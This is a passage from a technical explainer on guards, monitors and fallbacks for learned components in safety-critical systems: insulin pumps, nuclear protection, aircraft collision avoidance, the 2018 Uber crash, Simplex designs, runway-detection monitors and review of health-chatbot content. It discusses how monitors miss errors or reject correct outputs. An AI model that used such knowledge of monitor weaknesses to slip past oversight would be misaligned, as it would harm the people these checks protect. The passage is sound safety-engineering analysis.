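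The makers could make the guard more sensitive, but it would have to react at 5.6, or at 6.5 if the fallback is the preset rate. Both are ordinary healthy readings, so the guard would needlessly switch off the model many times a day. The makers could also shorten recovery with an alarm that prompts the wearer to eat sugar, which works much faster than withholding insulin, but the alarm would have to wake the wearer.

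Detecting the problem from the doses is better. The running-total rule does this by comparing two numbers that the pump already has. It reduces the third excessive dose before the pump delivers it, ten minutes after the first.

Developers of real systems have had to deal with the same delay. *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a controller on 100 simulated patients, with large meals and errors in the pump and sensor. The patients were at high risk of low glucose until the researchers made the controller calculate "insulin on board", the insulin delivered earlier that is still active, and adapt how cautiously it dosed. With both changes, the risk was low and the patients spent 86% of the time in the healthy range. The researchers made the changes together, so the result does not show the effect of counting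 insulin alone.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns "stay where recovery is possible" into a rule that a guard can apply to every action. Engineers define a quantity *h* that measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive when the system has room to spare, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For a system that acts in steps, the guard then permits only actions that satisfy

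*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(now),

where *γ* is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Each action can use up at most a fraction *γ* of the remaining margin. If *h* starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, however bad the AI's proposals are.

For the pump, let *h* = 0.5 − *E*, where *E* is the number of units the pump is ahead of the preset rate. With *γ* = 1, the pump can use the whole margin at once, and the inequality gives the running-total rule. If the model outputs the maximum dose every time, the pump delivers 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and then 0.1. With *γ* = 0.5, the pump can use only half of the remaining margin each time, so it approaches the same limit gradually. The same model outputs then lead to doses of 0.3, 0.25, 0.175 and about 0.14.

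If a proposal violates the inequality, the guard can replace it with the closest permitted action. Hobbs and colleagues describe this kind of filter as an alternative to Simplex. The filter interferes less and avoids abrupt switching between controllers, but it usually requires more computation.

The hard part is finding a suitable *h*. There must always be an available action that satisfies the inequality. For complicated systems, engineers may only be able to find an *h* that also rules out many safe states. The guarantee also depends on the model that predicts *h*(next). For the pump, this prediction is simple arithmetic about doses, so the rule is easy to prove. If *h* measured the margin in glucose instead, the guard would have to predict the effects of food, exercise and illness, and a wrong prediction would invalidate the guarantee.

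### Nuclear protection systems

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants usually arrange their protection in layers. The operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant approaches the edge of a safe range, a limitation system intervenes and keeps it running. If that isn't enough, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. If the control system let the plant approach that edge ten times a year and the limitation system corrected nine of those cases, there would be one emergency shutdown a year instead of ten.

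All three systems traditionally use conventional software. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that other industries could use AI on the upper rungs and a conventional system at the bottom. This fits the no-increase requirement well, because a shutdown system that works without AI can protect people from anything the AI does if it covers every hazard the AI can cause and acts in time.

A conventional fallback may be hard to find, according to Adelard's study for the UK nuclear regulator. If conventional software could do the AI's job, the operator would probably have used it instead, so the fallback is likely to be a human. The study also describes three kinds of monitor for AI in a plant.

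| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor | Whether the inputs are within the conditions the AI was designed for | Nobody may be able to define those conditions precisely enough to check |
| Health monitor | The AI's internal state, such as its confidence | It usually depends on the AI it is monitoring |
| Behaviour monitor | Whether the AI's outputs stay within fixed limits | Tight limits remove much of the benefit of using AI |

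Adelard advise against relying heavily on monitors meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, and recommend making the AI more robust to such inputs. Behaviour monitors are the most useful of the three for a safety case, because conventional software can enforce a limit on a valve or a flow rate without checking whether the AI is right. Adelard also recommend that the industry develop its assurance methods on AI with limited control, for example over a single actuator, before attempting full autonomy. The study gives no reliability figures for any of the monitors, so it supports the choice of architecture more than any particular level of safety.

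### Automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery is the most familiar medical use of this design. International guidelines now treat it as the standard of care for type 1 diabetes, according to *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery*. The guard was developed first. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* describes an early roadmap that started with pumps that stop insulin when glucose is low, then added prediction, and only later let an algorithm adjust the dose continuously. Most commercial systems still require users to announce their meals.

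In the trial *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump*, 36 adults used automated delivery for 12 days and an ordinary pump with a glucose sensor for another 12. The algorithm was a conventional predictive controller, without a neural network. With automated delivery, time in the healthy glucose range rose from 61% to 69%, and time below 3.9 mmol/L fell from 3.5% to 1.6%. The automated system was operational 90.2% of the time, so it was unavailable for an average of more than two hours a day. Because people use the fallback this often, the safety case has to treat it as part of normal treatment.

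Neural networks have now been used to calculate doses in small trials. At the University of Virginia, 15 adults tried a "Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas". It kept their glucose in range for almost the same amount of time as the university's existing algorithm and needed much less computing power (UVA's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*). Each participant was due to use the network for 18 hours (trial record in Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*).

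*Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) describes a longer trial, which compared a week of usual care with a week on a system called AIDANET in six adults. AIDANET's neural network uses about 1/300 of the memory of the algorithm it replaces. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that participants on AIDANET didn't have to announce meals, and that their glucose was in range for 67.7% of the week and below 3.9 mmol/L for 1.6%.

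The review also reports a retrospective analysis in which the network's doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units in 99% of cases, and did not differ when glucose was below 3.9. That agreement is close, but the analysis compared doses one at a time, as the fictional pump's first bench test did. If the network gave 0.032 units too much every five minutes, the excess would reach 0.38 units in an hour and more than 9 units in a day. The 0.032-unit limit also doesn't cover the other 1% of doses, which would be about three a day at one dose every five minutes.

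Six people using the network for a week would receive about 12,000 doses in total. Even if none was dangerous and all were independent, the 3/*n* rule would only support a claim that at most about one dose in 4,000 is dangerous. The trials are good evidence that a network can control glucose about as well as existing methods. A safety case would still need a limit outside the network to protect against a rare, large error.

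Detecting meals automatically is harder. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that recognises meals from glucose data and recommends insulin for them. It detected 83.3% of meals, taking 25.9 minutes on average, and about one in six detections was false. Missing a meal has roughly the same effect as the wearer forgetting to announce it, but a false detection can lead to insulin for food that nobody ate. The guard should therefore be stricter about extra insulin than about missing insulin.

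### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original version looks up each situation in a very large table that scores possible advice, such as "turn hard left" or "no turn needed". *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a neural network trained to imitate such a table, which reduced the storage needed by a factor of about 1,000.

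A network that imitates a table will sometimes disagree with it. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) therefore proposes a hybrid. Engineers divide the possible situations into small regions and try to prove mathematically that the network's advice is consistent with the table's throughout each region. The aircraft uses the network in regions where the proof succeeds, and keeps and uses the relevant parts of the table for the rest.

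The guard in this design only has to identify the current region, because the engineers have already worked out where mistakes are possible. It doesn't have to recognise a mistake during flight, so the table takes over with almost no delay. The drawback is that the hybrid needs more memory. If the proof failed in a tenth of the regions and the table's data were spread evenly across all regions, the hybrid would need about 10.1% of the original storage instead of 0.1%.

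Most learned components, such as networks that read scans, cannot use this method because they have no complete table of right answers to fall back on. Even for ACAS Xu, the proof shows only that the network agrees with the table. If the table's advice is wrong, or a sensor reports the wrong position for the other aircraft, both the network and the table can fail.

### Needless interventions

Users may stop trusting a guard that intervenes too often and switch it off. The best-documented guard is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which treats the pilot as the untrusted component. Hobbs and colleagues describe how it saved a student over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and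 pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

During development, one pilot said that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that pilots would not consider a recovery a nuisance if it started within 1.5 seconds of the last possible moment.

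The timing condition therefore sets the latest time the guard can act, and users' tolerance sets the earliest. The gap is 1.5 seconds for the F-16, but there is none for a pump that monitors only glucose, because the latest time to act has already passed when a reading looks alarming.

When dangerous proposals are rare, even an accurate guard can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 from the pump's model is dangerous, and that a guard catches all of these but also rejects one safe proposal in 1,000. In a year of about 105,000 proposals, the guard would intervene correctly about 10 times and needlessly about 105 times, so ten out of every eleven interventions would be false alarms. This would hardly matter if each intervention switched the wearer to the preset rate for five minutes, but if each one woke the wearer at night, many people would disable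 the alarm.

### Limits on what the AI may do

Winther and Fredriksen concede that a guard on the AI's output also limits how clever the AI's behaviour can be. In the pump, the running-total rule blocks the extra insulin that a wearer with an infection needs, even if the model has correctly recognised the infection.

The AI may also have to avoid good actions because they would trigger the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that correctly calculates that a manoeuvre is safe but would trigger the emergency brakes, so it has to choose a worse one. They conclude that engineers have to design the AI and the guard together, which makes it harder to add a guard to a finished product or to replace the AI without rechecking the guard.

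Designers of conversational systems face a similar choice. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) find that guards on language models can cover many kinds of behaviour weakly or a few kinds strongly. They also warn that a conversation can become harmful even when each reply is acceptable, just as each of the pump's capped doses was, and argue for guards that follow the whole conversation.

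### New faults from the guard

Every guard adds parts that can fail, and a guard that can override the AI can also override it when it is right. If the F-16's navigation system reported the wrong orientation, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers therefore added checks on the sensors and computers that Auto GCAS depends on, and it does not act if any of these has failed. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and at very low speeds. These exceptions are sensible, but the guard does not protect the aircraft while any of them applies, so the safety case has to list them.

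Guards can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. A simple system would avoid the ground first and might leave the airspace in doing so. A guard that considers both dangers could find a manoeuvre that avoids them, but it would cost more to develop and be harder to verify.

The pump has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its running-total rule limits how far the pump can get ahead of the preset rate or fall behind it. If glucose is already falling dangerously and the pump is 0.5 units behind, the rule would make the pump deliver the preset dose when the wearer needs no insulin. The makers have to give the low-glucose pause priority over the rule, and then check that a sensor stuck on a low reading cannot leave the wearer without insulin all night.

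## Systems with no independent check or no safe state

The insulin pump's running-total rule works because the pump can count its own doses without the model. A self-driving car has no such simple quantity to check. Its safety in driving on depends on what is in the road, which often only a learned component can identify. The pump can also return to a preset rate, whereas an aircraft whose AI fails at 10,000 metres has to keep flying.

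### A guard that relies on the AI's picture of the road

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the information a self-driving car needs into two models. The local model records the road layout, other vehicles and pedestrians around the car. The domain model describes how such things move, including braking distances and human reaction times. Engineers can write a domain model by hand, and a conventional guard can use it to check any manoeuvre the AI proposes. But the guard also needs a local model, and if it uses the AI's, any mistakes in that model carry over into the guard's checks. For example, if the AI has missed a pedestrian, the guard will leave the pedestrian out of its calculations and judge the road safe.

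Some systems can avoid this problem. If an unmanned aircraft is safe anywhere inside a fixed block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system can check that it stays there. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a check possible, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track. A car on a public road has no comparable check.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, and Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed how the software classified her. All but the first classification came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

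| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
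| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was still 74 metres away, and it needed about 42 metres to stop under the software's own braking limits. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her tracking history, including the evidence that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A guard that checked the car's actions against this local model would have found nothing wrong until 1.2 seconds before impact.

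At that point the software detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. The software was also designed not to brake hard if braking could make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The human operator, who had been looking down and had a television show streaming on her phone, started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

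The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. This simpler system would probably have saved her life, although the results may be optimistic, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling slightly above the 43 miles per hour for which Volvo had designed its pedestrian detection.

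### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to arrange AI perception, AI actions and guards. They call an architecture "assured" if engineers can guarantee stated safety properties. An architecture that is not assured may still behave well most of the time.

| Architecture | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI perception and AI actions, no guard | Not assured | Everything depends on the AI |
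| 2. As 1, with a conventional backup guard that has its own simple view of the world | Assured | The backup does not need the AI to be right |
| 3. As 1, with a guard on actions that uses the AI's local model | Not assurable | A perception error misleads the AI and the guard together |
| 4. Both guards, from 2 and 3 | Assured | The backup provides the guarantee, and the action guard makes it intervene less often |
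| 5. As 3, but the guard has its own AI perception and local model | Not assurable | Nobody can assure either model, and nothing compares them |
| 6. As 3, but two different AI perception systems build one shared model | Weakly assured | Each perception system may correct some of the other's mistakes |
| 7. As 6, with the backup from 2 | Assured | The backup provides the guarantee, with fewer demands on it than in 4 |
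| 8. As 7, with several backups for different conditions | Assured | A separate, assured detector selects the right backup |

All four assured architectures contain a backup guard that works without AI. The guarantee covers only the hazards that the backup can detect and handle, which limits its value for cars. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US government study that sorted 5.9 million road accidents into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

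They also consider whether the guard could work without information about how the danger arose, since a car can only brake or swerve in the last second before a crash. The guard would still have to detect the danger, and a forward-facing radar will not detect a car approaching from the side.

The verdict on architecture 6 depends on how engineers combine the two perception systems. Uber's car combined cameras, radar and lidar by giving priority to one sensor and then another, which contributed to the changing classifications. Bloomfield and Rushby call this method particularly poor. Better methods exist, but nobody yet knows how to assure them.

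### Different sensors, separate models and cruder checks

The most obvious partial remedy is to use different kinds of sensors, because fog that blinds a camera may not affect radar. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a self-driving golf cart that measured distance with both a stereo camera and lidar. The lidar was also supposed to stop the cart for obstacles in the camera's blind spot. In a laboratory test, the lidar missed an obstacle there or misjudged the distance. A fully virtual simulation had not revealed this problem, so a safety case needs evidence from physical tests that a second sensor covers the gaps in the first.

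Later changes can also undo the benefit. In a separate experiment, the same project retrained a neural network that detects attacks on computer networks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test items it had previously classified correctly. If a car's camera network happened to compensate for a weakness in the lidar, retraining could remove that protection while improving the network's average score.

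A guard can also build a simpler local model. The main system in a car has to distinguish cyclists from pedestrians and predict where each is heading. The guard could instead draw a generous box around every object and keep the car out of the boxes, without identifying the objects. That would have avoided Uber's problem with changing labels, although the guard would still need to track moving objects. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that a simpler model is more trustworthy, but say credible evidence for this is hard to produce.

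Emergency braking is cruder still. It needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and a formula for stopping distance, so engineers can assure it by conventional means. US rules will require it on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. But it may brake for no reason, brake harder than necessary or cause a rear-end collision, according to *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024).

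They suggest putting an AI safety system between the main system and the emergency brakes. For example, the main system might correctly recognise a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it, while the emergency system detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. A safety system that had detected the obstruction earlier could have changed lanes. This layer can be imperfect because it has the same role as the limitation system in a nuclear plant.

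In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby hope to assure the main model itself. The car would use its model to predict what its sensors will detect next, and treat a large error as a sign that the model is wrong. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, the car could infer that an undetected white truck is blocking the view, and slow down or change lanes. The idea is promising, but they do not present a working system with evidence that it is safe.

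### Narrow operating conditions, each with its own guard

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Narrowing this domain makes perception easier and removes some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby propose going further, with "micro-ODDs" each small enough for one simple guard. In city traffic, the guard could be forward radar with emergency braking. On a highway, the guard could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce speed earlier and more gently.

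The car then needs a selector to recognise which conditions it is in. If the selector chooses the highway guard on a city street, the car may have no effective guard. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2024 that the selector will probably need machine learning, but in their 2025 report they consider it conceivable to do without. Either way, telling a highway from a city street is much easier than recognising everything on the road, so engineers are more likely to be able to assure the selector than the main perception system.

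Uber had also restricted the software's operating conditions, but such limits help only if they exclude the hazards that the guard cannot handle. The software could drive only on mapped routes, at up to 45 miles per hour, and not in heavy rain or snow. Uber still allowed it to drive at night and on roads where people might cross anywhere.

### Synergistic Simplex

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, try to make a crude guard less disruptive by letting it use some of the AI's output. They start from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose guard finds obstacles by applying conventional geometry to lidar data. This guard always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least

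*kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres (fictional values). The guard can then detect an obstacle half a metre high from 30 metres away. With braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car can stop in that distance only if its speed is below about 22 metres per second, or less once engineers allow for reaction time. The guarantee therefore comes with a speed limit.

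Perception Simplex doesn't know where the lanes are, so it may make the car stop for something harmless beside its path. Synergistic Simplex adds two links between the guard and the AI:

- When the guard rejects an action, it tells the AI where the obstacle is and asks for a new action. It brakes only if the new action is also unsafe.
- The guard uses the AI's lane detection. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest.

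The guard may use an AI output only if that output is independent of the function being guarded, meaning neither feeds into the other. Lane detection meets this condition because the obstacle detector does not use it. An earlier processing step that feeds the obstacle detector fails the condition, because one fault in that step could make both the detector and its guard fail.

The researchers tested the lane link in a driving simulator by making the AI miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs of each design in each situation. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the car hit it every time with the AI alone and always stopped with either guard. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there were no collisions, but the car completed only one of ten runs with Perception Simplex and seven of ten with the new design. With the link that lets the AI replan, the car completed 29 of 39 runs in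 a different simulator. The researchers have not yet tested both links together.

Synergistic Simplex is less safe than Perception Simplex when lane detection and obstacle detection fail at the same time. For example, suppose a missed obstacle always causes a dangerous action in an unguarded car, a lane error does so half the time, and a lane error also misleads the guard half the time. If both detectors fail, the probability of danger is 100% without a guard, 50% with Perception Simplex and 75% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues accept this because a car that can't detect its lane is unsafe anyway, and they don't claim that either design protects it.

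That is reasonable, but their definition of independence covers only the flow of data. In the experiment, both outputs came from one AI model using the same camera and lidar, so glare, for example, could affect both. The proof also assumes that sensors work and obstacles do not move, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road, as in Tempe.

### When stopping is not safe

Both Simplex designs protect people by stopping the car. On a motorway, a stationary car may be hit from behind. The proof covers only what is in front of the car. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a patient on a ventilator needs the next breath within seconds. A nuclear reactor must still be cooled after it shuts down, because its fuel continues to produce heat.

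Engineers call a system "fail-safe" if it can protect people by stopping, and "fail-operational" if it has to keep running. A fail-operational system needs a reduced mode, a simpler service that keeps people safe until the system reaches a safe state. For example, an aircraft could fly a fixed route to the nearest airport on a conventional autopilot, and a ventilator could deliver breaths at a fixed rate and volume until a nurse arrives.

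For a system that stops, the safety case has to show that it can stop in time and that people are safe afterwards. For a system that switches to a reduced mode, it has to show that a safe action is available in every state where the AI might hand over, and that each such action leads to a state with another safe action. Bansal and colleagues explicitly assume this in their proof. For an aircraft, safe actions have to remain available until it is on the ground.

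The reduced mode also has to work without whatever has failed, which is especially difficult for a car. To move from a fast lane to the hard shoulder, the car has to detect the lanes and the surrounding traffic. If the AI's perception has failed, the car may be unable to stop safely where it is or reach the hard shoulder safely.

Finally, the reduced mode has to last long enough. Suppose a reduced mode fails on average once in 10,000 hours of use (all numbers here are fictional). If a ventilator needs it for ten minutes, until a nurse arrives, the chance that it fails is about one in 60,000. If an aircraft needs it for two hours, the chance is one in 5,000. If the aircraft's AI hands over once in 1,000 flight hours, the reduced mode would fail in use about once in 5 million flight hours. For that to happen only once in a billion flight hours, the reduced mode would have to fail no more than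 once in 2 million hours of use.

To meet the no-increase requirement, a ventilator's fixed settings must also be no worse for the patient than the earlier care. Settings that a doctor chose on admission may be wrong two days later, so staff have to keep them up to date even while the AI is working well.

### Monitors for vision-based landing

An aircraft that lands with the help of a camera faces both problems, because only AI can find the runway in the image and the aircraft cannot pause while somebody checks. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested whether monitors could detect a runway detector's mistakes on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the detector had not seen in training. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images by a strict standard for locating the runway.

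The researchers tried three monitors. The domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range for a normal approach. The input monitor rejects images with unusual amounts of brightness, saturation, detail or edges. The model monitor compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections in training. The percentages below are shares of all images.

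| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together, the monitors roughly halved the undetected errors by rejecting 48% of the wrong results. But they also rejected 39% of the correct ones, so they were only slightly better than random rejection. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to about 17.7%. The model monitor discriminated best, rejecting about 20% of the wrong results and 8% of the correct ones.

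On deliberately degraded images, the input monitor sometimes eliminated undetected errors by rejecting every image. It did this with moderate blur, for example, even though the detector was still right on 58% of those images. With moderate frosted blur, it missed most of the detector's errors.

Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their categories and tested images one at a time, but a landing provides a sequence of images that a monitor could check for consistency. They conclude that these monitors reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems. With all three monitors, the aircraft would need another way to find the runway for about 41% of the images, so the fallback would have to be a full landing system.

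### What aviation and road standards accept

Aviation already has a standard for guards, ASTM F3269, but Europe's detailed rules for AI in aircraft are still proposals. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published draft specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and proposed a new issue of its AI guidance in June 2026. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a trade report, said that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. The agency's summary for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026) lists neither that second proposal nor a final rule.

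The draft specifications respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The conference summary calls for evidence that the AI performs reliably within its declared operating domain, so a guard is unlikely to replace all evidence about the AI. Independent checks do count in one area, where an AI tool may not need qualification if the aviation organisation using it fully and independently verifies its output. According to the summary, simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

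ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, covers safety and AI in cars. ISO published the first edition in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a step short of a full international standard. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case. It has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the safety case still hold. For example, a car that often passes within a metre of pedestrians may have a faulty sensor or a flawed safety case, even if it has never hit anyone.

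A more general standard, ISO/IEC TS 22440-1, is meant to set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI. DIN, the German standards body, lists it on its page *Artificial intelligence* as a project that began in February 2025. The published document on the subject, ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), offers guidance but sets no requirements.

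Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that the main safety standards for road vehicles and aircraft software prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable AI output, but they argue that their proof justifies an exception for Synergistic Simplex. A regulator considering an exception would need evidence that lane detection and obstacle detection rarely fail together, which the proof does not provide.

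## Testing content modules

A self-driving car's guard may have nothing reliable to compare with the AI's perception of the road. The problem is easier if the AI only chooses what somebody reads. In many health apps, clinicians write messages, rules or exercises in advance, and a learned component decides who gets which one and when. Each message, rule or exercise is a content module, a working term for any separable part that holds or produces what a patient, clinician or operator sees. If the list of modules is finite, reviewers can check all of them before release.

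### The selection argument

Woebot Health, a mental health company, used this design for its chatbot. Gallagher and Srinivasan (2023) explain in *AI at Woebot Health* that the company mostly used language models to sort a user's message into a category, and then sent a reply that a person had written. In their view, this mitigates "any risk that would stem from unexpected model outputs".

That is true only if every module is acceptable for every person who could receive it. Let *h*(*m*, *s*) be the expected harm to a person in state *s* who receives module *m*, and let *h*₀(*s*) be the expected harm to the same person at the baseline, such as the care they had before the app. The condition is

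*h*(*m*, *s*) ≤ *h*₀(*s*) for every module *m* and every state *s*.

A state is whatever reviewers need to know about the person, such as "sleeping badly" or "recovering from an eating disorder". Suppose the AI sends module *m* to people in state *s* with probability *p*(*m* | *s*). Their expected harm is the sum of *p*(*m* | *s*) × *h*(*m*, *s*) over all the modules. This is a weighted average of the *h*(*m*, *s*) values, which are all at or below *h*₀(*s*), so it cannot exceed *h*₀(*s*). The system therefore meets the no-increase requirement for any probabilities, even if the AI always makes the worst choice.

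However, the states have to be narrow enough. Suppose 10 in 1,000 anxious users come to harm at the baseline, with or without lung disease (all numbers here are fictional). A breathing exercise with long pauses harms 5 in 1,000 of those with healthy lungs and 200 in 1,000 of those with lung disease. If 2% of anxious users have lung disease, the average is 0.98 × 5 + 0.02 × 200 = 8.9 in 1,000, which is below the baseline, so the exercise passes. But an AI may have learned to send it to people who mention breathlessness, and many of them will have lung disease. The harm among the people who receive it could then be far above 10 in 1,000. Reviewers should therefore treat anxious people with lung disease as a separate state.

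### Tessa's scripted replies

Approved text can be wrong for the person who receives it. Tessa was a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders in women at risk, and its first version could send only prewritten replies. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users. When Tessa asked people what made them feel good about themselves, one user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Tessa also asked when users had felt best about their bodies. One said it was when they were underweight, and Tessa sent its standard reply, which said this was awesome and included an offer to help them feel that way more often.

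The team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording, which is acceptable in more situations. They also used an AI classifier to label each answer as positive, negative or unsure, so Tessa could send a matching reply. The classifier makes a wrong reply less likely, but only the neutral wording protects users when the classifier is wrong.

*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* cites the "great qualities" reply as evidence that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because an AI algorithm helped to choose its replies. Chan and colleagues' account suggests a simpler cause, which is that Tessa had only one standard reply to that question. In their account, the classifier was part of the remedy.

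After many of these changes, the team found only a few minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments. Reading the transcripts took at most 60 hours over six months, which is little time for a safety test. But the reviewers had no scoring guide and were judging their own product. Chatbots of this type are still in use, and *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* reports high user satisfaction with one, though satisfaction is weak evidence about rare bad replies.

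### Reviewing 480 pairs

A fictional app for stress and daily habits has 40 modules and 12 user states, so reviewers have to judge 480 pairs of module and state. At ten minutes a pair, this takes 80 hours. Fixed rules that block some pairs reduce the work.

| Rule | Pairs blocked | Pairs left | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 480 | 80 |
| In three crisis states, the app shows only its crisis page | 117 | 363 | 60.5 |
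| Six messages about food go only to people in two of the other nine states | 42 | 321 | 53.5 |

The two rules remove a third of the pairs. The rules work only if the app knows the person's state without relying on the AI, for example from a questionnaire, a medical record or a sensor. The walking app HeartSteps had a rule like this, which stopped it from suggesting a walk if the user's tracker showed that they were already walking.

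Suppose 200 of the app's 10,000 users are in a crisis state and the questionnaire misses one in ten of them. The app then assigns 20 people in crisis to some other state, and they can receive any module allowed for that state. Reviewers should therefore still ask how bad each blocked pair of state and module would be. If the AI decides who is in crisis, one mistake can lead it to choose the wrong module and also switch off the rule that would have blocked that module.

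A module that fails in several states is often easier to rewrite than to block. For example, "Well done!" may be wrong in five of the twelve states and could be replaced with "Thank you for telling me", which is probably acceptable in all of them.

### Wrong choices, repeats and combinations

Reading each module once is not enough, because the AI can still send modules to the wrong person, too often or in a bad order.

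| Test | How to run it | A failure it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each module alone | Clinicians and users read it with each permitted state in mind | A cheerful reply reaches someone who is grieving |
| Wrong selection | Replace the AI with code that chooses at random, then with code that chooses the worst permitted module | A message about weight reaches someone with an eating disorder |
| Repetition | Send the same module many times in a week | Daily reminders of a missed goal become discouraging |
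| Order and combination | Send modules in different orders and close together | "Go to bed an hour later" and "Get up an hour earlier to exercise" cost someone two hours of sleep |
| Omission | Send nothing, or something that ignores the person's main need | Someone in danger gets no route to human help |
| Default | Switch the AI off | The screen stays blank |

Combinations of modules quickly become too numerous to review. Forty modules give 1,600 possible sequences of two, or 19,200 across the twelve states, and reviewing them all would take 3,200 hours. The practical solution is to limit the total, as with the insulin pump's capped doses, for example by allowing one message about sleep a week.

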